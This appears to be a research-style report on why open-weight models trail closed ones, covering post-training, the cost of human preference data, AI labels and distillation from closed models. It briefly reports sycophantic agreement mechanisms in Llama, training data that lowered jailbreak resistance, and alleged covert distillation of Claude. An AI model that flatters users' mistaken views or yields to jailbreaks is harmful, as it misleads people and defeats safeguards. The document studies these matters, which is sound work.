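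More compute does not guarantee a better score. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, took an estimated 380 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scores 137.7, below the January 2025 version of R1, which took about a hundredth as much compute. GPT-4.5 was not trained for long reasoning, so this comparison favours post-training. It does not show how GPT-4.5 would have scored with the same kind of reasoning training, and its larger base might well have gained more from that training than DeepSeek's did.

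The boundary between pretraining and post-training is also blurred, which makes the gap harder to attribute to either phase. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, counts midtraining as part of pretraining, although developers such as Ai2 use it to prepare a model for post-training. GLM-4.5-Air-Base, for instance, already has its own chat format for reasoning.

Same-base experiments hold all preparation of the base model fixed, so they can miss part of what a laboratory's post-training team contributes. If a closed laboratory moves its best reasoning data into midtraining, its advantage will look like better pretraining, even if the same people made the data. The share of the gap attributed to post-training therefore depends on where one draws the line between the phases.

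### Does post-training teach or bring out?

Many researchers think post-training mainly brings out abilities that the base model already has. In their launch post for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues call it the craft of "eliciting powerful behaviors" from a base model. If this view is right, the base model limits how far open-weight developers can catch up through post-training alone.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests this for RLVR by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

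pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The study found that RLVR raised pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but did not let the models solve problems that their base models could not solve even with many attempts. It concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to follow reasoning paths that the base model could already produce. In contrast, training on a stronger model's outputs often did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

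This is a demanding definition of a new ability. Suppose the base model solves a problem 2% of the time. With 256 attempts, it has a 99% chance of at least one success, so the problem counts as within its capacity. If RLVR raises the success rate to 80%, the gain would count as more efficient sampling. But for a user who asks once, the trained model usually solves a problem that the base model almost never could. Some of the base model's successes in 256 attempts may also be lucky guesses.

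The distinction is even weaker on long agent tasks. If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training that only makes each step more reliable could therefore produce an agent whose results the base model would almost never match. The study covers the RLVR methods of early 2025 and suggests that larger-scale training, better exploration and interaction over many turns might extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

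Research on models' internals gives some support to the eliciting view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to examine why models agree with a user's mistaken opinion. It focuses on attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. The mechanism was already present in the base model. Post-training left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged, but more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest heads that carry the user's opinion, from 0.051 to 0.116. The study covers one habit in one small model, so it is limited evidence about how models learn to write software or do research.

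Even if the eliciting view is entirely correct, the gap could come from post-training. Two laboratories might have equally good base models, and one might bring out much more of what its model can do. The three versions of GLM-4.5-Air started from the same weights but differ by 17 points on average.

### What share can the evidence assign?

The Llama experiment gives a usable estimate for 2024 of the post-training gap between fully open recipes and open-weight releases. With the same base model, the gap ranged from about 2 points in Ai2's favour to 4 points in Meta's. This estimate does not apply to the agents of 2026. Rufus-Air shows that a team with public data can still beat an open-weight developer's older post-training by a wide margin, but nobody has compared a fully open recipe with DeepSeek's or Moonshot's current private pipeline on one of that developer's own base models.

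The evidence does not show what percentage of the gap between open-weight and closed models comes from post-training. DeepSeek gained more than 8 points with little extra training compute, while OpenAI's two models from August 2025 used very different amounts of training compute and scored more than 8 points apart. Either post-training or pretraining could therefore produce a gap of the observed size. Post-training probably contributes something, since the DeepSeek and GLM results show that changes to it can move scores by more than ten points.

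A closed laboratory could help show how much of the gap comes from post-training by running its current post-training pipeline on a public base model, such as DeepSeek V3 Base, and publishing the score. The score would still depend on how well the pipeline suited a base model that the laboratory had not prepared for it.

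## How much human data do closed labs buy?

A closed lab's post-training could beat a public recipe because of its methods or because of the people it pays to write and judge answers. Outsiders know little about the methods, but they can find some evidence of the payments. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, received about $560 million from AI developers in the first half of 2026. Open-weight developers buy human data too, but Ai2 bought none for Tülu 3.

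### Four kinds of human data

Developers use human-written answers, called demonstrations, for SFT, and human preference comparisons for reward models and DPO. Experts also write problems for models to practise on. These problems can be too hard for current models. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading the answers to such a problem. Rubrics allow developers to use reinforcement learning for work that no program can simply mark right or wrong, such as a financial analysis.

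A single project can produce several kinds of human data. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people invented questions that users might ask a chatbot. They wrote an ideal answer to each question, then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

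### InstructGPT and Llama 2

The figures for these two models come from their developers' papers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for InstructGPT, slightly more than Lambert's round figure of 10,000. It used another 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels. About 40 contractors who had passed a screening test did the work.

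For the reward model, each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,000 prompts would produce roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These totals overstate the amount of information, because pairs from one ranking are closely related. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data.

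Meta bought far more for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not this data, so the larger of the two disclosures comes from an open-weight developer, not a closed lab.

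### What 1.4 million comparisons would cost

In Interconnects, Lambert estimated at the start of 2025 that a human comparison costs about $5 to $20. At those prices, Meta's data would have cost

1,418,091 × $5 ≈ $7.1 million, or 1,418,091 × $20 ≈ $28.4 million.

The upper figure is probably too high for Llama 2. Lambert estimated the total cost of its post-training, including staff and demonstrations, at roughly $10–20 million. Even if Meta had spent all of that on comparisons, each would have cost only $7 to $14. Both estimates are Lambert's, so their rough agreement does not confirm either one.

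Simple comparisons can be much cheaper. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), an academic study, collected 2,000 rankings and 4,000 individual ratings from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk for $1,000, or about 17 cents per judgement. At the workers' wage of $18 an hour, $5 pays for about 17 minutes of work before any supplier's margin, which is a plausible time for writing a prompt and holding a conversation. Llama 2's comparisons came from dialogues with an average of 3.9 turns.

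Lambert's range is less useful for specialist work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters in October 2026 were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys to train models, which is $20 for every three minutes of work.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The most specific recent figures are for Mercor, whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The news site The Information obtained them in a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) reported them in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue, or roughly $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models.

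This press report is better evidence than an estimate based on staff numbers, but it does not give any single lab's spending. Mercor also sells model evaluation, so not all of the money bought training data, but labs also buy from Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI, whose sales are not in the total.

Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or about $409 million for the first half of the year. The company says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If that was also true in the first half, they earned an average of about $525 each per week. Someone earning $45 an hour, the starting rate in one of its copywriting advertisements, would make that in less than 12 hours. The typical contractor therefore either works part-time or earns far less than the advertised rate for attorneys.

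Spending on post-training can grow without a matching increase in the number of comparisons collected. Lambert estimates that Meta spent several times as much on post-training Llama 3.1 as on Llama 2 but used a similar amount of preference data. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to define good work in fields without automatic tests. A lawyer may spend hours writing a rubric that is then used to grade thousands of answers, so the number of records is a poor measure of what this money buys.

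Open-weight developers also buy human data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, an average of about $83 million each. The estimate may include some purchased environments, and it excludes spending on Chinese suppliers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek Chinese model developers as customers.

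Chinese developers also buy records of people using software. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) quotes industry insiders who say one record of a user's actions costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440). A complete record of a work task can sell for about 10,000 yuan. The founder of one profitable app company was tempted to sell such data after hearing what DeepSeek and other developers would pay.

Based on these figures, closed American laboratories appear to outspend Chinese ones, since Mercor alone earned more from model developers in six months than the six Chinese laboratories in Forbes's report spend with American firms in a year. But both totals are incomplete, and neither separates closed developers from open-weight ones. The difference between open-weight developers and fully open projects is much clearer.

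### What open projects can afford

Even a small preference-data contract would have been a major expense for Tülu 3. Lambert's post-training textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of such a contract at about $500,000. In the Tülu 3 launch post, Lambert and colleagues write that open groups could not afford data budgets of even $100,000 to $1 million, and many rely on AI-generated labels instead.

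Buyers face other obstacles besides cost. Suppliers have limited capacity and favour large orders and well-known customers, so a new group may wait weeks for specialists in mathematics or coding. Suppliers' standard terms also often prohibit buyers from publishing the data.

Nvidia has paid for human comparisons and published them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 40,476 comparisons, up from 9,125 in its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. At Lambert's prices, a set of this size would cost roughly $200,000 to $800,000. Nvidia collected at least three judgements per comparison, so the cost would be several times higher if the price applies to each judgement.

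Lambert calls the HelpSteer sets the largest recent human preference data released for models. Anthropic's older public sets on helpfulness and harmlessness are larger, with a combined 166,353 comparisons, but Wang and colleagues consider them lower quality because the answers came from weaker models and the checks on annotators were limited. In 2023, Meta had 35 times as many comparisons for Llama 2 as HelpSteer3-Preference offered two years later.

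### Instructions, quality control and the model's own answers

Lambert writes in his textbook that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he says instead that very few have, with HelpSteer as the best example.

HelpSteer3-Preference is nearly an exception. Its paper prints the guidelines that told annotators when to skip a task, how to rate correctness and clarity on five-point scales, and how to justify their choices. But even Nvidia does not seem to know everything about how its suppliers worked. Annotators from Scale AI tended to call one answer clearly better, while those from another supplier, Translated, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give stronger judgements, or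 that the prompts may have differed in difficulty.

Annotators' instructions determine what their labels mean. Nvidia asked its coding annotators to consider comments and programming style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, a test that requires picking the correct answer from a pair, while one trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons scored 66.7%. The coding annotators were also judging comments and style, which JudgeBench doesn't measure, but someone who hadn't seen the guidelines might conclude that they were careless.

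OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a copy. For most commercial models, outsiders cannot compare the instructions with the data, or the data with the model's behaviour.

Quality control accounts for part of the price. For each HelpSteer3 comparison, Nvidia collected three to five independent judgements, kept the three that agreed most closely, and discarded the comparison if even those differed widely. Meta found that the choice of supplier could markedly affect the finished model. Lambert expects buyers to throw out much of the data delivered early in a contract, and thinks labs have probably wasted millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model.

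Model developers have become stricter about the data they buy. 虎嗅网 reports that they now train with and without a purchased dataset to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. It also relays claims that some suppliers have experts put their names to AI-generated data. A group that cannot afford to run these training comparisons would have trouble spotting such data.

A public dataset also lacks answers from the model a team is currently training, and spending more on annotators would not fix this. Reward models work best on answers like those they were trained on, so Meta kept collecting comparisons of answers from the latest versions of Llama 2. HelpSteer3's answers come from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A team training a different model in 2026 can learn from the dataset what people generally prefer, but not which of its own model's new behaviors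 people dislike.

### Does more human data help?

Returns on demonstrations seem to diminish early. Meta got better results when it set aside millions of examples from other sources and used fewer examples written to its own standards. It stopped collecting these at 27,540. The team inspected 180 examples and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those written by people. It moved its annotation budget towards comparisons.

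OpenAI's results also support using a small set of suitable demonstrations. The version of GPT-3 trained on about 13,000 prompts did slightly better than two versions trained on public collections, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. However, OpenAI's contractors judged the answers on prompts like those in its own training data, which gave its demonstrations an advantage.

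Comparisons kept helping for longer. Meta trained reward models on increasing amounts of its weekly data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. Touvron and colleagues don't estimate how much each additional comparison improved the chat model. Disagreement between people also limits accuracy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, and reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose comparisons they had been trained on.

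Nvidia's results let readers compare different amounts of data on the same starting model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. RM-Bench, like JudgeBench, tests whether a reward model prefers the correct answer.

| Training data | Comparisons in the set | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| General, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
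| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| Science and mathematics only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |

Using more than four times as much data improved the scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. The science and mathematics comparisons gave almost the same results as the full set with an eighth of the data. The sets also differ in their prompts, annotators and models, so these results don't isolate the effect of quantity. They do show that adding comparisons can hurt when they reflect different standards. The reward model trained on the English sets was much more likely to favor a long wrong answer than the multilingual one, and combining all the data gave worse results on each test than the better of the two.

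How a developer uses the data also matters. When Nvidia trained reward models to write a critique before giving a score, those trained on the larger set did better by 1.0 point on RM-Bench and 3.1 on JudgeBench. These models need more than a hundred times as much computing per judgement, so they are less practical for reinforcement learning.

Small gains in a reward model can also accompany larger changes in the assistant trained with it. Nvidia used the reward model trained on the 32,413 English comparisons for reinforcement learning on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and Llama's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult chat requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. An older reward model from the HelpSteer2 project produced about three-quarters of that gain, raising the score to 80.7. The two reward models had different starting models and training prompts, so the additional human data may not account for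 all of the 6.3-point difference.

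## Can synthetic and AI-labelled data replace human annotation?

Ai2 avoided buying human comparisons for Tülu 3 by having a language model judge the answers. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that an AI judgement costs less than one cent, while a human one costs $5 to $20. AI labels have matched human labels in direct comparisons on summaries and helpful chat. The evidence is weaker for matters of taste and safety, and it is missing for specialist work.

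### From prompts to preference pairs

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, set out the procedure that many open recipes have since followed:

1. Collect prompts. They took 63,967 from six public datasets.
2. Sample answers from several models. For each prompt they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to the small Alpaca 7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so that a family's writing style would not become a sign of quality.
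3. Have a judge model score the answers. GPT-4 read all four together and gave each a score from 1 to 5 for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with written reasons.
4. Form pairs. The answer with the higher average score counts as preferred. UltraFeedback contains 340,025 pairs.
5. Train a reward model on the pairs, or use them directly for DPO.

For Tülu 3's 8B model, Ai2 started from 271,000 prompts, sampled answers from strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B, and had GPT-4o score them. It then paired the best answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's labels at about $10,000, or just under 4 cents per prompt. That is more than Lambert's figure of one cent because the judge scores several answers to each prompt. At Lambert's prices, one human comparison per prompt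 would have cost $1.4 million to $5.4 million.

Lambert says that, in his experience, AI feedback only became good enough for RLHF once models were as good as GPT-4. Open groups therefore replaced human annotators with a closed model as their source of feedback.

### Direct comparisons of AI and human labels

The cleanest experiment is Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which trained reward models on the same answer pairs, once with the original human labels and once with labels from PaLM 2 Large. Each reward model was then used to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model, and human raters judged the results. The table also includes two comparisons from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 reward-model project described below.

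| Comparison | AI labels | Human labels | How the outcome was judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the SFT model | 71% | 73% | Human raters |
| Helpful chat: wins against the SFT model | 63% | 64% | Human raters |
| Harmless chat: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% | Human raters |
| Skywork: gain from filtering public pairs | 0.1 points | 2.3 points | Reward-model benchmarks |
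| Skywork: Tülu 3 8B data against HelpSteer3 | 68.7 | 68.2 | Reward-model benchmarks |

When Google's human raters compared the two models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful chat. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Because the raters were human, bias in a model judge cannot explain the result. The harmlessness result is harder to interpret because raters only marked whether each answer was harmful, so a model that declined every request would have scored 100%.

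The judge's quality also mattered. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human labels 78% of the time, and the smallest version only 63%. People agree with each other on 73–77% of comparisons in that dataset, but Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator was confident, which probably made the judge's task easier.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) got a much less favourable result for AI labels in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started with a trained reward model and added public preference pairs, filtered either by language models or by people. Filtering by language models may have added little because other models had already labelled much of this data. The human annotators could use search engines and language models, provided that they made the final decision. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model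 by 0.4 points, while those using the full procedure improved it by 3.2. Much of the gain from human annotation therefore came from people working with tools.

Each of Skywork's human labels cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, far less than Lambert's range. Its annotators checked existing answers, which took ten seconds to five minutes, and some of the paper's authors labelled pairs without pay.

Liu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each popular public dataset. The model trained on Nvidia's human-labelled HelpSteer3 did about as well as the one trained on Tülu 3's AI-labelled data, although the two datasets differ in size and prompts. The model trained on 100,000 human votes from Arena had the best score on a test of real human preferences, 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7% across all seven tests. It may have done better on the first test partly because the prompts and voters were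 similar to those in its training data.

UltraFeedback shows the same pattern. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four test sets. Adding three human-labelled datasets raised this to 71.0%. Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points on the three tests that came from the same sources as the added data, but by only 0.1 points on the fourth, which came from a source not used in training. The model seems to have learned from the human labels what particular groups of people wanted on particular tasks, and little about preferences in general.

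A newer comparison, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), tested classifiers rather than assistants. It trained four hate-speech detectors for TikTok on labels from people or from language models. Three of the four worked better with the AI labels, which cost a tenth as much. This required splitting the judgement into smaller questions, much as UltraFeedback splits quality into four scores. Most of the detectors trained on AI labels leaned more towards false alarms than those trained on human labels.

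### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can also combine the two sources. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first have a language model label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels and calculate for each pair

margin = r(answer labelled better) − r(answer labelled worse).

A large positive margin means that the label fits the patterns in the rest of the data, so it is probably right. A strongly negative margin suggests a mistake, and the method reverses the label without human review. People label pairs from the uncertain region in between. The reward model then trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

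On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on a set of Reddit summaries, this method matched the accuracy of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human labels. At Lambert's prices, human labels for 100,000 comparisons would cost $30,000 to $140,000 instead of $500,000 to $2 million. The method assumes that the language model gets the easy cases right. If the model misunderstands what users want, its errors can look consistent and receive large margins. Xu and colleagues therefore have people check a small sample of the high-margin pairs first.

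### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues argue that the preferred answers in AI-labelled data don't always have to be better than what the model in training could write. If they did, such data would be of limited use. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are weak. DPO makes this plausible, because its loss depends on how far the model separates the two answers, not on how good the better one is.

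They first tested the idea on bold headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged.

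In the larger experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's preference data but kept its prompts and Ai2's 8B SFT model. Without using a judge, they always labelled a small model's answer as better than that of an even smaller model from the same family.

| Preference data | Average of 11 capability tests | Average of 6 safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 | 92.6 |
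| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 | 89.3 |
| Tülu 3: strong models, GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 | 85.5 |

Training on the best weak pairs worked about as well as training on Tülu 3's data, although GPT-4o rated the weak pairs' preferred answers lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44). The model trained on weak pairs has a slightly higher average score because of AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model picks the winner. Without that benchmark, both models average 66.1. No human raters compared them.

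Mathematical analysis of a simpler case helps to explain the result. Suppose that a student and two teachers are linear classifiers, and let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that 1 is perfect. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, in the direction of the difference between the teachers. The first steps improve the student if

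(α_better − α_worse)(1 − α_student²) > α_student × overlap,

where the overlap measures how far that direction reinforces the student's existing errors. With many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Language models learn from similar web text, however, so their errors may overlap more than random ones would.

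The hypothesis also has limits in practice. Gains grew with the quality difference up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer responses from Qwen's 72B model over those from its 32B or 14B model made it worse, possibly because this lowered the probability of good answers. The student had already learned from stronger models during SFT, so the experiment does not show that weak data is enough for a whole post-training recipe.

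Ai2 used the idea in Olmo 3. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports that the team added weak models to the pool, took the worst answer as the rejected one and included pairs based on model size. They ran into problems that the original research had not covered. Trained models identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Scores on hallucination tests improved while the model seemed to make up more in actual use, which the team traced to a bias towards length. One SFT model was worse than another before DPO but much better after it, so the team could not choose the best starting point from SFT scores alone.

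### Where AI labels are less reliable

Skywork measured how often different annotation methods agreed with its carefully checked human labels. Language models alone agreed on 75% of objective comparisons and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools agreed on 81% and 76%, so the models trailed them by about twice as much on subjective comparisons. Language models guided by human notes and similar human-labelled examples did best, at 93% and 84%. The people who made the reference labels had used AI tools themselves, which may have favoured the assisted methods.

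On mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues found language models more efficient and reliable than their human annotators, who were not experts in every field. None of these experiments compares AI labels with those of paid lawyers or doctors, so they do not settle whether AI can replace specialists. Lee and colleagues recommend keeping trained human experts as the standard in medicine and law.

Judges also have biases. Lee and colleagues found that their judges' choices depended on which answer came first, especially with smaller models, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o label their best weak pairs, the trained model's answers were about 200 characters longer than with the size rule, though overall scores were similar.

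These biases can also distort evaluation. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label their training data and to judge the resulting model, then checked 266 of the comparisons with people. The model's average win rate was similar under both judges, 67.3% with GPT-4 and 64.3% with people, because larger differences on individual test sets mostly cancelled out. GPT-4 gave the model a win rate 15 points higher than people did on one of the three test sets and 11 points lower on another.

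Using several judges may not solve this. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 comparisons and found that language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while people agreed with each other close to 80% of the time. The models may be more consistent, but if they share a bias, a majority vote will preserve it. A panel of similar models is also a poor substitute for annotators from different cultures, whose disagreements may reflect real differences in what people want.

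Answers from a single model can make the training data less varied. The preferred answers in Geng and colleagues' best weak set contained 40% fewer distinct two-token sequences than Tülu 3's, even though they were 60% longer on average. This comparison covers only the data, so the trained model's answers might still vary.

The delta approach can most directly cause harm by reducing safety. In the table above, the datasets that raised capability most also lowered safety most. Training on the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B lowered average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) from 90.1 to 74.7. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, so always preferring the larger model's responses probably made the student easier to jailbreak too. Resistance also fell, to 79.1, with Tülu 3's GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the prompts, which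 both datasets share.

### What human data adds for closed labs

Closed labs use AI labels too. An early example, Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. At the start of 2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that all the frontier labs still used human data for parts of training and evaluation, although AI could take over most stages with "good enough" results. Lambert also describes a shift from using AI judges to compare answers to having them grade answers against rubrics.

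It is therefore still unclear how much human data improves a recipe that already uses good AI labels. Ordinary human comparisons may add little. Tülu 3 came close to Meta's models without any purchased comparisons, and Lee and colleagues found that combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone. But their experiment used small models and public annotations, so it is weak evidence about the value of the specialist work that closed labs now buy.

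## How much open performance is borrowed from closed models?

A developer that cannot afford to hire specialists can train its model on the outputs of a closed model whose developer could afford them. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, suggests that Chinese laboratories prefer this because it is far cheaper than hiring people and gives much of the same quality. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accuse several Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly and on a huge scale. If they are right, some open-weight models owe part of their scores to the closed models that analysts compare them with. The public evidence includes many counts of queries but no direct measurement of how much this training contributed to the scores.

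### Four kinds of borrowing

The simplest kind is copying answers. A developer sends prompts to a closed model, saves the replies and uses them for SFT. This can pass on the closed model's format and tone, and whatever facts and solutions the prompts happen to bring up. It passes on less than distillation in the original, technical sense, in which the student trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities. For each token, that method minimises

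KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)],

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible token v. Closed models' APIs do not expose the necessary probabilities, as Lambert explains in Interconnects. The borrower sees only the token that the teacher chose, and minimises −log q for that one token. For the same reason, developers cannot use a closed model as one of the specialists in multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

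A student model learns more from copying a teacher's reasoning traces than from copying its answers alone. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its final answer. If the prompt is 47 × 86, the answer gives the student only "4,042" to imitate. A full trace also contains 47 × 80 = 3,760, 47 × 6 = 282 and the addition, so the student can learn each step. Longer traces show the teacher noticing a mistake and trying another approach. A summary such as "multiplied by the tens and the units, then added" gives the plan without the intermediate results, which the student must learn to produce by itself. OpenAI therefore hides its models' traces, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training, though Anthropic does not say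 by how much.

A developer can also use a closed model as a judge, to label preference pairs (as Ai2 did with GPT-4o) or to grade answers against a rubric. Each judgement provides only a verdict or a score, but it applies to the student's own output. The student can pick up the judge's standards and biases, but it is not strictly limited to the judge's level, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

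Finally, a closed model can write tasks and graders for reinforcement learning. The student then learns from its own attempts, and if the grader is reliable, the student may become better at the task than the closed model. The student's developer still has to pay for the computing that the attempts require.

Anthropic reports all four kinds. It says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, that Z.ai (Zhipu) had it write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Xiaomi had it reconstruct the software environments behind recorded coding sessions.

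### From copied style to copied reasoning

Early experiments suggested that open models gained little capability from imitating closed ones. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on more targeted tests the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from improving base models than from imitation.

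Training on reasoning traces gave a very different result in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, most of them reasoning traces, and used no reinforcement learning on these models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that around 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of training, and lists the following scores for R1 and the fine-tuned Qwen models.

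| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Differences between the experiments can reconcile the two results. DeepSeek used about 27 times as many tokens as the largest experiment of 2023, its examples included the reasoning steps, and Qwen 2.5 was a much better base model than anything open developers had two years earlier. The tests were also close to the training data, which was the exception Gudibande and colleagues had already found. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA but several orders of magnitude on MATH. GPQA depends more on knowledge, which a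 student model cannot easily learn from a few hundred thousand examples.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the same 32-billion-parameter base. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled one. But in March 2025 Alibaba reported 79.5% for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Alibaba has not published the examples it trained QwQ on before reinforcement learning, so they may include other models' outputs. Still, distillation from R1 doesn't seem to be the only way to get a good reasoning model, though it takes less compute.

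### Stronger models are not always better teachers

In experiments that change only the teacher, the strongest model is not always the best teacher, at least for small students. This is evidence against borrowing as the main explanation for open-weight performance, which would lead us to expect the strongest closed model to be the most valuable teacher. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on reasoning data. Their students learned more from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 is stronger on several of the tests. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.2 million examples with QwQ as the teacher, scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's own distilled 7B.

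*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that students of up to 3 billion parameters often did better when trained on shorter reasoning or on a smaller teacher's output. A small student probably can't follow a strong model's reasoning when it skips steps, so it learns to imitate the wording instead. *Stronger Models are NOT Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which paired 20 teachers with five base models, found a similar pattern for ordinary answers.

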